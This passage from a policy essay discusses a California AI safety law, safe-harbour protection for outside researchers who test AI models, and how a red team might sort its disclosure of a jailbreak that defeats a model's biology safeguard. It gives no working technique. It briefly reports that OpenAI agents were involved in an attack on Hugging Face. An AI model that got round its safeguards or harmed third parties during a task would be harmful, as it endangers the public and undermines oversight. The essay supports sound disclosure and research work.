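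A company may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law, but not merely to avoid embarrassment. It must describe the kind of material it cut and justify the cut, as far as it can without revealing the secret. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

This would make it harder to do what OpenAI did in its GPT-4 report, which gave competition and safety as joint reasons for a whole list of omissions. But the law requires only summaries. A company that leaves an awkward result out of a summary hasn't redacted anything, so it has nothing to justify. The company still runs some risk, because the law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith.

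Keeping the originals is useful, since the crash report and Haywood's memo came to light only because somebody had kept them. However, the law sets up no routine review of redactions. Five years is also a short time to keep the originals, given that Judith Loether obtained the crash report more than 50 years after her father died.

Only the state's Attorney General can sue for a penalty under these rules. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company the law counts as large. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly. Legislators also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and dropped a requirement that companies publish risk assessments of models they use internally.

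The remaining protections are strong for the people they cover. A company may not use a contract or a threat to stop a *covered employee* from telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If she sues for retaliation and shows that her report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have treated her the same way without the report. Large developers must also let her report anonymously inside the company and update her every month.

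The new whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer outside that group who happens to find a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The new protections also exclude contractors, bug bounty participants and anyone who goes to a newspaper. This is a defensible compromise for a dangerous technique, which officials can investigate without publishing it, but it is less satisfactory for a scandal that officials choose not to pursue.

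Companies send their reports of critical incidents, and summaries of the risks from internal use, to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The public can't request these documents, because the legislature reasoned that they might contain information that could threaten public safety if disclosed. Some surely will, but the law exempts them all, even a report that would reveal only that the company was slow to act. The office will instead publish anonymised totals, starting on 1 January 2027. These totals will give some indication of how many incidents companies report, but they won't show whether any company's redactions were justified.

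### Outsiders who look for themselves

AI companies' terms of use often forbid what an outside researcher must do to test a model's safeguards. If she tests them without an invitation, the company can close her account or threaten to sue, and can say with some justification that it is enforcing a safety rule. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies offer a *safe harbour*, a promise not to take legal action against researchers or suspend their accounts if they test in good faith and follow the usual rules for disclosing flaws.

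In 2025, Longpre and another group of colleagues extended the idea by calling for standard flaw reports, broad disclosure programmes, and a better way to pass reports on to everyone affected. Passing reports on matters because a technique that defeats one company's model may also work on another's.

A safe harbour helps guard against pretexts because researchers don't need the company's permission to investigate. But if the company decides whether a researcher acted in good faith, it can withdraw protection from those whose findings it likes least, so an independent body would be a better judge. The safe harbour also needs a deadline after which researchers may publish. Without one, they could be restricted as tightly as the participants in Anthropic's and OpenAI's bounties.

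Outside researchers can see some evidence, such as a company's internal logs, only if the company lets them. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate what its agents had done. The scope of such an investigation is one of its most important terms, because a company can give investigators complete freedom on one part of an affair and keep them away from another. OpenAI didn't bring in outside investigators for the related compromise of its own infrastructure, as NPR reported.

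The power to redact matters as much. Suppose a company may delete anything "security-sensitive" from an investigators' report. It could reasonably remove the details of an unrepaired flaw, but it could also remove the date on which its staff first noticed the problem. If the report doesn't show that something was cut, readers will assume it is complete. Better terms would let the company delete only certain kinds of detail, such as working attack methods. The investigators would mark every cut, say whether they agreed with it, and keep the right to publish their conclusions. Anyone weighing the findings of METR and Redwood, or of any other invited investigator, should read the terms on access and redaction first.

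### Sorting a red-team report

These rules are easier to apply to the parts of a document than to the whole. Suppose that on 1 March an outside red team finds a way round the safeguard that stops a company's AI model from answering dangerous questions about biology. The team tells the company the same day and sets a 60-day deadline. When the deadline passes on 30 April, the technique still works. The team could sort its findings like this.

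| Finding | Published on 30 April | Published after the repair | Shown only to vetted people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safeguard failed | The name of the model and the fact that it failed | Confirmation that the repair holds | Nothing more |
| How serious the failure is | A broad rating, and who gave it | The failure rate, 17 of 20 test questions | The subjects on which the model gave the most useful answers |
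| How the team tested | The number of testers, the hours they spent, what counted as a failure, and how the answers compared with a web search | A sample question with the dangerous parts removed | The full questions and answers |
| The exact technique | Nothing | Nothing, unless a later review finds it harmless | All of it, to the company, a government institute and other developers whose models may be vulnerable |
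| The company's delay | The date of the team's report, the deadline, and the fact that it has passed | The date of the repair, 9 June | Nothing more |

The testing method should mostly be public because critics need it to identify a bad test. Navaie would require every red-team report to state who the imagined attackers are, what limits the testers worked under, and what counted as success, and to include a public summary, even when the full record of the attacks stays private.

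The first entry is the most debatable. Announcing that a named model has failed tells attackers that their search will succeed, and the Frontier Model Forum's brief generally advises against naming a model with a serious weakness. The team publishes anyway because the company has missed its deadline and a university that gives the model to its students could then add its own checks. If the company could show that a repair was a week away, the team should probably wait that week.

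The technique stays private even after the repair, since an old jailbreak can suggest a new one, but the team can still criticize the company. On 9 June it could write that it had reported a serious failure on 1 March, that the company had missed a 60-day deadline, and that the repair had taken 100 days. Those facts wouldn't help an attacker. The company could reply with its own dates or argue that a hasty repair would have blocked legitimate medical questions, and readers could judge the reply without knowing how the safeguard failed.

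If the company calls the report an information hazard, the team can ask which entry it means. The company would be right about the technique, which the team has already withheld. If it means the delay, it would have to explain how a terrorist might use a date. It can do so until the weakness is repaired, because the missed deadline reveals that the weakness is still open. After the repair, that explanation no longer applies, and the most likely remaining reason for withholding the date is the one that section 1.7 forbids American officials to act on.

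The public shouldn't have to trust the red team either, because it might exaggerate to win attention or clients. A government institute with access to the technique could run it and publish a sentence such as "we repeated the attack on 2 May, and the safeguard failed on 16 of the 20 questions". Neither the company nor the red team should pay the institute.

Some cases are harder to sort. If the technique is very simple, even an outline of the test may give it away, so more of the method has to move into the last column. If the company has released the model's weights, people will keep running old copies that the company can't repair, so the team may never be able to publish the entries that were waiting for a repair. The team could still publish the date it warned the company and whether the company released the weights after that warning.
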